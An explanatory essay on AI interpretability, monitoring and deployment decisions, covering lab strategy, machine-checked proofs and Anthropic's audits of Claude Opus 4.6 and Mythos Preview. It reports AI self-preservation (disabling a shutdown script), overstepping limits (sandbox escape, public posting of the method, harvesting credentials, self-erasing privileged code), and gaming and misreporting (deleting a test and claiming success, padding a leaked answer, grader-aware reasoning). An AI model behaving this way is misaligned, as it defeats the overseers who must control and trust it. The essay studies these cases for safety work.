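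In Goodfire's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence that made full explanation look hopeless. A famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took neurons like this as a sign of superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. If that were the usual pattern, each neuron would hold a nearly arbitrary mix of concepts.

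Cammarata went back to that image network, InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had seemed interpretable. He attributes this mainly to flaws in the network's design, and says weak tools made the problem look worse. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls his general theory a working hypothesis.

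This would remove one of the main obstacles, and possibly the most discouraging one. It also casts doubt on Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that single components reveal little. But understanding most neurons would not make it easy to prove that a fault is absent. In a model with 10 million neurons, interpreting 99% would leave 100,000 uninterpreted. A commenter on Nanda's post, who had a background in neuroscience, thought that the fundamental problems would remain even when researchers can record every neuron and run any experiment they like. Many people assume that such access would let neuroscientists understand the brain, and interpretability researchers already have it with neural networks.

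### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, citing both disappointment and opportunity. Ambitious work, both its own and others', had made less progress than the team had hoped. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that had come to matter most, that of large models working for a long time, using tools and writing long chains of thought. Sparse autoencoders still made substantial errors when reconstructing activations, and the team saw no sign that these errors would disappear. Networks designed from the start to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable systems.

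Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as scheming and cheating, and researchers had learned to test their methods by training known faults into a model and trying to find them. The team could now check its work against a practical task, and it regretted not having done so earlier. In 2024 it had spent much of its time making sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features, without learning what the improvements were good for.

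Under the new policy, the team tries the simplest method first, even if that means not looking inside the model at all. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal when it saw a message that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They stopped investigating there because they had a cause they could test and an easy way to fix it.

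The team still considers complete reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers, though its members disagree about how much effort it deserves. A commenter on the announcement objected that nobody can say in advance what a deep scientific discovery will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have justified their work by listing practical benefits due within 10 years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that when researchers must beat simple outside methods on a task, the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they explain anything. This selection does real harm if full explanation is achievable, but less if people must decide about deployment long before anyone achieves it.

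### Why Anthropic did too

Anthropic's interpretability team made its own change a year later, mainly because other people at the company needed its help. Lindsey writes that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a weaker safeguard, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The incidents in which models attacked real computer systems also have to be investigated, which often depends on finding out what a model was "thinking" or what in its situation led it to act. The team therefore wants results that can help soon.

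The team found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but it is making progress on tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools in production, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An unreliable tool can become more necessary just because the alternatives get worse. Suppose that reading the chain of thought misses 10% of serious problems, and that an internal monitor with independent errors misses 50%. Together they miss 5%, so adding the monitor reduces the share missed by 5 percentage points. Now suppose that models write down less of their reasoning, and reading the chain of thought misses 40%. Together the two methods miss 20%, so adding the monitor reduces the share missed by 20 percentage points. The monitor is four times as useful even though it has not improved, but the company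 is less safe because more problems are missed overall.

### A diagnosis is not a cure

Even if people did understand a model completely, they might still be unable to make it safe. In 1993, researchers identified the mutation that causes Huntington's disease, but decades later doctors still had no cure. Similarly, knowing that an AI model has a bad disposition does not guarantee that training will remove it. The models that Dubiński and colleagues retrained on good conversations passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled code.

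Developers could use what a tool shows about a model's internals to correct the model. But training a model against any detector can make the detector less informative, because the model may learn to avoid triggering it while keeping the fault.

Control can also come without much understanding. Anthropic's researchers could reduce Sonnet's test awareness without knowing how it worked, and people used willow bark for pain long before anyone could explain it. A developer therefore can't treat understanding or control as proof of the other. Engineers have to show that a repair works even when they can explain the fault, and after finding one that works, they still have to look for cases where it fails.

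A finding also has to persuade the people who make the decision. One commenter under Nanda's post, who works on limiting the damage a deceptive model can do, doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince others of its deception. An executive who must cancel a valuable product may reasonably ask to see it do something wrong. Another commenter thought internal evidence could be persuasive in a clear case, such as a model that activates concepts from advanced bioengineering while it writes a cake recipe. Even then, the evidence would mainly justify a closer look, since a harmless association with yeast might have activated those concepts.

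### Harm that doesn't come from inside the model

A developer could understand a model perfectly, find no fault in it and still release something dangerous. If a model is honest, obedient and very good at finding security flaws, a criminal can use all three qualities. In that case, the developer needs to know who will use the model and what they will be allowed to ask of it.

Circumstances can also make a well-understood rule harmful. Someone could have understood exactly how a model used the asthma rule and still sent those patients home, because no examination of the model would have revealed that the hospitals' intensive care had kept them alive.

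Suppose two bookshops set their prices by computer. One program always charges 1.3 times its rival's price, and the other charges 0.99 times. Each owner understands their own program completely. But each time both programs update, the price rises by about 29%, and after 20 rounds a £10 book costs more than £1,500. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this with a calculator, but each owner knew only one, and studying it further would not have helped. Companies whose AI agents deal with other companies' agents will often be in this position, with far more complicated rules.

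### When an explanation makes people too confident

Understanding can make a deployment more dangerous if people overestimate how much they have. The psychologist Bob Rehder, whom Hendrycks and Hiscott quote, wrote that looking for explanations encourages learners to search for general patterns and may cause them to "overlook exceptions". A tidy account of how a model handles loans could lead a bank to stop checking the unusual cases that the account doesn't cover. An explanation can also seem plausible without being right, as the explanations of random networks in the dead salmon study did.

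One commenter under Nanda's post feared that people would come to think their tools caught everything and would make decisions on that basis. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. An internal audit that detects 60% of such faults, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance of a fault is now

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

The audit has more than halved the risk, so it was worth doing. But if the company wrongly believes that the audit detects 99% of faults, it will estimate the remaining risk at 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of nearly 40.

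The mistake does harm when the company acts on it. Suppose that before the audit the company planned to let the model only draft messages for staff to approve, a role in which a hidden fault would cost £1 million. Reassured by the result, the company instead lets the model send messages and move money by itself, where the same fault would cost £10 million. The expected loss more than quadruples, from £100,000 (10% of £1 million) to about £430,000 (4.3% of £10 million), even though the model has been examined more closely.

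Another commenter extended this worry to tools that work extremely well. If interpretability became so reliable that people left much of the oversight to it, they might neglect the other parts of the problem, and a fault it couldn't detect could do great harm before anyone noticed. A developer can reduce this danger by measuring how often its tools fail, for example by planting known faults in test models and counting how many the auditors find. The results apply most directly to faults like the ones somebody thought to plant.

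## When is it reasonable to rely on something nobody fully understands?

Doctors regularly use treatments that nobody can fully explain. They have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used cases like this to argue against a general demand that medical AI be explainable. In his view, carefully testing whether a treatment works matters more than having a theory of why it works, and the same is true for a system that reads scans.

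A trial can show that a drug works without showing how. In an invented example, a coin toss decides which of 1,000 patients get lithium and which get a placebo. Over the next year, 200 of the 500 patients on lithium relapse, compared with 300 of the 500 on the placebo, a gap of 20 percentage points. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 6. The coin toss also spreads other causes of relapse roughly evenly between the two groups, including causes nobody has thought of. The doctors can therefore conclude that lithium prevents relapses without knowing how it acts on the brain.

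London also thought that doctors had often trusted theories too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more cancer, and dying more often, than those who took neither. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one, some patients will get the wrong diagnosis as a result.

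London read the pneumonia case differently from the researchers who feared the asthma rule. The hospitals' records showed who died under the usual care, and the rule was right about that. A hospital could have used such a model to find patients who needed more care than they usually got, but not to decide whom to send home, because the records didn't show who could safely go. London therefore wanted regulators to approve each system only for the particular decisions on which someone had tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. This makes his argument a weak defence of general AI systems, which people buy largely because they can do things nobody has tested.

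### Reliable processes or readable models

Juan Durán and his co-authors have a broader theory of when people may trust a computation they can't follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone can know the temperature from a thermometer without knowing why the liquid in it expands. Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations and name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

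- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions
- the history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts.

Durán calls the theory computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies it to algorithms in general. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time and people have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of several kinds of evidence like those above. None of that evidence requires anyone to see the algorithm's internal workings. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists another kind of evidence, acceptance by the communities that use an algorithm.

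The theory fits a weather simulation well, because physicists wrote its equations and forecasters check its predictions against the actual weather every day. It fits a general AI system less well, because developers specify and code the training procedure, but people need to trust the rules that training produces. Users' acceptance is also weak evidence if the model tends to flatter them. "Most of the time" is a low standard for an agent. An agent that does 10,000 jobs a day and gets 99.99% of them right still gets one wrong every day, and the harm depends heavily on which job that is.

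Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks people should avoid the problem by building models they can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a separate method. Such an explanation is a second, simpler model, so it is likely to be wrong about the first one somewhere. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and Carlson go further and argue that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless it is absolutely necessary, and they doubt that it ever is. They also complain that most people don't try to build a readable alternative. During the California wildfires of 2018, for instance, Google replaced the US government's air quality index with an outside company's secret model.

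Rudin and London disagree partly about how much accuracy a readable model gives up. For the pneumonia patients it gave up little or nothing, so choosing it would not have caused any more deaths. London would still have warned that doctors who see a readable graph are tempted to mistake a correlation for a cause. General language models are a harder case for Rudin because nobody has built a readable one of similar ability. Taken strictly, her rule would keep such models out of all high-stakes decisions.

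Some tasks don't require relying on a system nobody fully understands. A bank could use a general model to help write a short scorecard for loans, check every weight on it, and use only the scorecard. Where that isn't possible, a person can make the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against letting black boxes act autonomously in medicine, but not for ruling out every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

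### How far is a general model like a drug?

Some AI models already recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which a drug like lithium can't do. This is the most serious weakness in the analogy, because a bigger trial doesn't fix it. Drug trials have a similar problem with patients, some of whom feel better just because they expect to, so doctors give half of them a dummy pill and don't say who got it. Developers likewise try to hide from a model that it is being tested, but they don't always succeed.

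A drug also has few uses. Doctors give lithium for a handful of conditions, and they test patients' blood regularly because a harmful dose is not far above a helpful one. They can do this without knowing how lithium affects mood, but they have to know what harm to look for and how to measure it. For a general model, nobody has a complete list of the harms. If testing one use took 1,000 cases, testing 10,000 uses would take 10 million, and customers would soon think of more uses. Results carry over to some extent, since a model that translates well into Spanish probably translates well into Italian too. But a model can also behave badly only when someone mentions a particular subject, such as fishing.

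Lithium is a chemical element, so half a century of evidence about it concerns the same substance. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new version may not behave like the old one. For example, telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark greatly reduced its cheating, but made little difference to Fable 5.1. A company could collect better evidence by keeping one version in use for longer, though its customers would have to wait for improvements.

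Other differences between AI systems and drugs matter less than they seem to. Neural networks and the human body are both extremely complicated, and a drug trial tests the drug and the body together. Copies of a model all have the same faults, but lithium tablets are also identical, and a drug with a hidden side effect can harm thousands of people before anyone notices. How quickly the harm arrives does matter. Tablets harm patients one at a time, which gives doctors a chance to spot the pattern and stop, while an agent that controls a hospital's network could do all its damage in one action.

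### How far is it like an employee?

Hospitals let surgeons operate without examining the surgeons' neurons. They can ask surgeons to explain their decisions, but London points out that people often make up such explanations afterwards, and that several different explanations may fit the same decision. So not understanding an AI system's mechanism can't by itself be a reason to reject the system. But hospitals have other evidence about surgeons, and some of that evidence isn't available for an AI system.

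A hospital can learn a lot about a surgeon from a short interview and some exam results because surgeons resemble other people, and the interviewers already know what people are like. They can assume that a surgeon who passes the exams won't make elementary mistakes in ordinary conversation, and that a programmer who writes careless code won't start praising Nazis as a result. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, even though it learned from human writing. The same test result is therefore weaker evidence about a model, and developers have to collect evidence that an employer already has.

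A track record can be better evidence about a model than about a person. A surgeon might perform a few hundred operations a year, while a popular model handles millions of conversations a day, and its developer can repeat any of them with one detail changed. But the record of a person or a model covers only the powers and temptations they have had so far. A bookkeeper may have a clean record until the first theft, so employers limit what one person can do, audit the accounts and require a second signature on large payments.

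Requiring a second signature works much less well when both signers are copies of one model. Two clerks picked at random are seldom both dishonest, but if a model is dishonest, its copy will be too. The copy's signature therefore adds no protection, just as a second test adds none if it always fails on the same cases as the first. A model from a different developer would be a better second signer.

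Legal liability is the difference people mention most often between relying on a surgeon and relying on an AI model, and it may be the easiest to fix. A surgeon can be sued or lose their licence. A model has no money to pay damages, but a court can make the company that built or used it pay, which gives the company a reason to be careful. However, liability doesn't show whether a particular model is safe, and it works badly for harm so large that no company could pay for it.

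### A proof that nobody had read

Sometimes people can check what a system has made instead of examining the system itself. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is connected to how prime numbers are distributed. It states that every input at which the function equals zero has real part ½, except −2, −4, −6 and so on.

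Alpöge published no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), announced "full confidence" that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

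1. Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Computers can do most of this, but people have to answer the first question. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is never equal to *c*ⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as a perfectly good statement, though nobody could prove it. In other cases the code proves something true but less interesting. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

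People had very little to read for the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly twenty lines that formally state the hypothesis and some related theorems, and tests what each clause is for. One clause excludes the input 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. If it had given 0, a version of the statement without that clause would have been false even if the hypothesis is true.

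The fourth question became more pressing in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, though he had never seen an agent try this without being asked. He had written a checker and included a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That checker and several others accepted the Riemann proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published their own checks, so nobody had to take Anthropic's or Claude's word that the proof was correct.

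Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof, cutting it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). Rubinstein checked the short version and found that it proved exactly the same statements. He has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI. The second draft was 265 pages and still depended on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the result was true while they were still working out why.

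A readable proof can be less trustworthy than an unreadable one. In the same week, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

### What a proof checker leaves open

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers of machine-checked results about lattices, the grids of points that HAWK also relied on. The most prominent result is a new way for a quantum computer to solve problems about structured lattices, which have a regular algebraic pattern that makes encryption faster. Web browsers and messaging services already use ML-KEM, a standard based on these lattices. The proof shows that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than people had expected as *n*, the size of each structured block, increases.

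This doesn't tell anyone whether ML-KEM is safe to use. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power 5 × (log₂ *n*)²:

| *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2³²⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2⁵⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2⁷²⁰ |

The new attack is vastly better when *n* is 4,096 but useless when *n* is 256, the size ML-KEM uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), estimates that the real attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest version of ML-KEM. Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist sceptical of the excitement over machine-checked proofs, makes the general point in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a theorem about how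 the computation an attack needs grows doesn't imply that anyone can carry out the attack.

Deciding what to do therefore took judgement as well as a proof. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised organisations that already used the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change was more likely than the attack to expose their data. CIRG recommended continuing to adopt the standards, but at the highest security level each application could support, since it expected the attack to improve. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) wanted more use of systems based on other kinds of mathematics, a field in which he has a company.

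The result is also a reason for caution about track records. Cryptographers had trusted structured lattices partly because the best practical attacks gained nothing from the extra pattern. They had just the sort of evidence Durán describes: experts, tests and a history of failed attacks. But the value of a history of failed attacks depends on how capable the attackers were, and a more capable one has now found a use for the pattern.

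A valid proof also doesn't show that the system that wrote it behaved well. Buzzard was asked to look at 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic had generated to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He put them in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. For the same reason, the Lean and Mathlib communities checked an inert copy of the Riemann proof that could not run any commands. Lean would still have accepted the proof if an agent had stolen computing time or read someone's email while working on it.

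Physics has nothing like Lean. In *AI's black box problem* (2026), Malone asks what happens if AI gives physicists answers that they don't understand. They could test such an answer by experiment, but only under the conditions they can create. Imagine that an AI system studies pendulums released from up to 10 degrees and produces the formula

period = 2π√(length ÷ gravity)

In that range the formula is accurate to about 0.2%. But for a pendulum released from 90 degrees, the true period is 18% longer than the formula predicts. Nobody could have learned this from the experiments at 10 degrees. A physicist who had derived the formula would know that it replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which is almost correct for small swings but badly wrong for large ones.

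Here understanding gives people an idea of where a good record stops applying, which the record itself doesn't. London's rule offers a cautious substitute, since people can refuse to use the formula beyond 10 degrees. That is easy when the range is an angle, but with a general model it is often hard to tell whether a new request is inside the tested range.

### Could people prove that a system will behave?

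Some researchers want to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world, as Lean proves things about numbers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states what must not happen. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

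Suppose an AI system decides each hour how much of a drug a hospital pump gives a patient. The specification is that the amount in the patient's body must never exceed 10 units. According to the world model, at most 80% of the drug remains after an hour, so

next amount ≤ 0.8 × current amount + dose

The hospital adds a lock that stops the pump from giving more than 2 units an hour. If the amount is now 10 or less, it will be at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10 an hour later. The same is true of every later hour, so the amount can never exceed 10. Nobody has to look inside the AI system to establish this, and the guarantee would hold even if the system always requested the most harmful dose.

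Now a patient arrives with damaged kidneys, and their body keeps 90% of the drug each hour. If the system gives the full 2 units every time, the amount rises from 10 to 11, then to 11.9, and eventually approaches 20, twice the limit. The proof is valid, but it assumes that patients clear the drug faster than this one does. The main objection to guaranteed safety is that the guarantee depends on the world model being right, which a proof can't show.

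Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer. They ask for a model that covers every effect relevant to the specification, not a complete model of the world, and they recommend erring on the side of caution where possible. The hospital could make its guarantee cover more patients by assuming that up to 95% of the drug remains. To keep the amount below 10, it would then have to limit the dose to 0.5 units an hour. But a patient who keeps 80% would never build up more than 2.5 units, which might be too little to help.

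The approach still has an advantage, because a doctor can read the figure of 80%, dispute it and measure it in patients, which nobody can do with a weight in a neural network. People still need to understand the pump and the patient, but doctors already know a good deal about both.

Formal proofs also take much less effort to produce than they did in 2024. If Claude can help write 17 million lines of valid proof about prime numbers, the verifier's part of the work may no longer be the main obstacle. Breitner's checker, whose guarantee depends only on set theory, shows how well the method can work in pure mathematics. Formal proof has worked less well for physical systems. DeMillo recalls on Number 10 that enthusiasm for it in SIFT, a NASA project in the 1980s, exceeded what the project had achieved, until an independent review exposed the gaps.

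People must still write a world model and a specification that can be checked, which can be difficult even in mathematics. The AI company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The pump needed one number, but a world model for a hospital's computer network would have to include every device on it, along with staff who share passwords. A world model for an assistant that writes to customers would have to predict what people do after they read a message, and nobody can yet write that down well enough to prove anything from it.

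## What part does interpretability play in real deployment decisions?

No developer has proved that a general assistant is safe to release, because nobody can write down a good enough model of the world around it. Companies instead collect several kinds of evidence, and a few senior people decide whether it is sufficient. The companies publish much of this evidence in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe in detail how interpretability has figured in these decisions, because the company looks inside its models before releasing them and reports what it finds.

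### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company decided to release the model in February 2026. Specialist teams tested whether the model could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or automated AI research, and a separate team criticised their report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decided what protections the model needed. Meanwhile, other researchers looked for misalignment by reading records of staff using the model, running thousands of simulated conversations and examining the model's activations.

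The internal tools mostly helped to explain odd behaviour that someone had already noticed, such as the model's habit of answering English prompts in other languages. In another case, during training, the model correctly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. At one point it wrote, "I think a demon has possessed me." The answer key wrongly gave 48, so training had rewarded the model for writing it. The researchers traced the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model was reading the question, which suggested that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

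The tools also changed the researchers' explanation of the rigged calculator case. The researchers had found active features related to deception and wondered whether Claude meant to deceive the user. Tracing the calculation showed that Claude's own earlier answer had more influence on its response than the calculator's. The deception features became active only after Claude had responded, and a description of its activations at that point referred to a deceptive response. The researchers concluded that Claude had not intended to mislead anyone but had afterwards recognised that its report was misleading. A user can reject the report without knowing this. It matters more to the developer, who might otherwise train the model not to lie when the misleading report had a different cause.

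Internal methods played a larger part in deciding how far to trust the other tests. Apollo Research received an early version of the model on January 24 and a second on January 26. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without many more experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. The UK's AISI had three working days to test the model and found no sabotage of safety research. But when AISI showed the model a real conversation and one AISI had simulated, the model identified the simulation 80% of the time.

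Anthropic's researchers tried to get around this by subtracting patterns for test awareness from the model's activations and rerunning their tests. Subtracting one of the four patterns made the model moderately more willing to help people with harmful requests, but rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime all stayed close to zero. This is only partly reassuring, because descriptions of the model's activations in the blackmail test still often referred to a test after the subtraction. The researchers had therefore not really observed a model that treated the scenario as real. They also suppressed test awareness while the model answered biology questions, in case it had been deliberately underperforming, and its scores did not change.

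Anthropic used interpretability, improved tests and the model's behaviour in trial use to judge that the model's awareness of being tested was not preventing the company from learning about important problems. No sign of misalignment it found, by any method, affected its deployment decision.

One of the harder judgements depended on evidence that was much less technical. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out a dangerous ability to automate AI research, so the company relied mainly on people's impressions of the model and a survey of its own staff. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the outside critic thezvi agreed with the release but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to assess later models reliably.

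### Twenty-four hours with Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview looked much more capable than Anthropic's earlier models while it was still in training. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own computer systems, so for the first time it held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes about a dozen assessments that staff ran in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from colleagues, suppressed the model's awareness of being tested during an automated audit, and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights.

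The model refused to steal them. The reviewers found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, although they noticed that the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. Staff began using it on February 24.

The review missed the worst behaviour, which emerged only as people used the model. Anthropic later said that the automated auditor struggled to imitate very long working sessions, that only a small group had access, and that a one-day deadline encouraged people to look for blatant faults. Some of the behaviour was also extremely rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. At a rate of one in a million, the reviewers would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no cover-ups even if they had examined 100,000 sessions that day.

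Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It found a way onto the internet and emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. It had not gained access to its own weights, which were on a separate system. In other cases, it searched the memory of running programs for passwords and similar credentials, or shut down other people's work when asked to stop a single job.

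### What the activations added

Anthropic's researchers later examined the model's activations from some of these sessions. In one, the model needed to edit files that it did not have permission to change. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and it designed the code to erase itself afterwards. In a comment, the model explained that this would keep later comparisons between files tidy, which is plausible. But features related to strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and the verbaliser's description of the step was "cleanup to avoid detection". The activations gave a reason to doubt an explanation that a busy reviewer might have accepted.

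In another session, the model had been told not to look at database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so the researchers thought the search was probably an accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error around it to avoid suspicion.

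Anyone who read the model's reasoning could already see the cover-up, because the model had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". It was much harder to tell from the text whether the first search was an accident, so the internal evidence was most useful here for that innocent part.

Sometimes the tools could not establish what the model understood about its own actions. In one case, a user asked the model to sign and submit a piece of code, but it lacked the credentials. When it said so, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for the credentials more and more aggressively, and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active throughout. The researchers concluded that the model recognised the danger, but neither the features nor the descriptions clearly indicated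 that it knew it was doing something wrong.

They then tested what the "unsafe and risky code" feature did by turning it up and down in the same session. When they turned it down, the model never considered searching the memory and tried to do the job by ordinary means. When they turned it up strongly, the model also searched less often, because it stopped and refused. The feature could therefore contribute to either breaking a rule or refusing to, so an alarm that sounds whenever it is active would catch some models about to break a rule and others about to refuse.

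The researchers also took sessions that had ended in a destructive action, such as deleting files nobody had asked the model to delete, and had the model continue from just before the action. Adding patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more likely, while adding patterns associated with frustration or paranoia made them less likely. This would have been hard to guess from the transcripts. The researchers suspect that the negative patterns made the model stop and think. A developer who trained a model to be calm, hoping to make it safer, might want to check whether the training made destructive actions more likely.

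The researchers gained all this understanding after the actions had taken place. They knew which sessions to examine because a person or a monitor had noticed the actions, and by then the public posts were already online. The understanding could still help prevent the next incident, for example through the monitors that Anthropic now runs in production.

### Unstated reasoning about the grader

The most striking internal findings came from training, where the model seemed to be thinking about how a grader would mark its work but wrote nothing about it. In one of the two cases Anthropic describes, that of the forbidden macros, the model added a false line to its code, and the line was labeled a "compliance marker" in the descriptions of the model's activations.

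In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth, previously passing test. The model deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one, and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its written reasoning never mentioned grading, but the descriptions did at about 10% of the points in the transcript, and included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

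Both cases call for caution. In the second, the instructions told the model that most of its reward depended on the failing tests, so the verbaliser might have generated a plausible worry from those instructions. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for thinking about a grader. Anthropic's researchers trusted the descriptions because grading came up in them so often, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a grader feature. They did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

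If the finding is right, it matters a good deal for deployment, because much of the case for releasing a model depends on people or other models reading its work and reasoning. A model that privately considers how its work will look to the reader could learn to produce work that looks good, and the reader would have no reason to suspect it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, included the grader case in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which compares the model's behaviour with a list of warning signs that people may be losing control of an AI system.

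As with the macros, an ordinary check would have caught the deleted file, for example a program that compared the files before and after.

### What changed because of the findings

Interpretability had its clearest practical effect on training. Anthropic's researchers chose features related to cheating, deception and similar concepts, and checked how active those features were in samples of the model's training sessions. An AI model sorted the sessions in which a feature was unusually active, and people read the most worrying ones.

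One of these alarms exposed a fault in a training task. The task required the model to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them. The model got around this by emptying the files instead. The final result gave no hint of a problem, but a feature related to guilt was active while the model planned the workaround. Rewarding the model for this might have taught it that ignoring apparent restrictions is acceptable, and that lesson could spread to other situations, as happened with training on insecure code.

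Anthropic sometimes corrected problems it found this way, but it never rewarded or penalised the model directly for its feature activity. Amodei had recommended this restraint.

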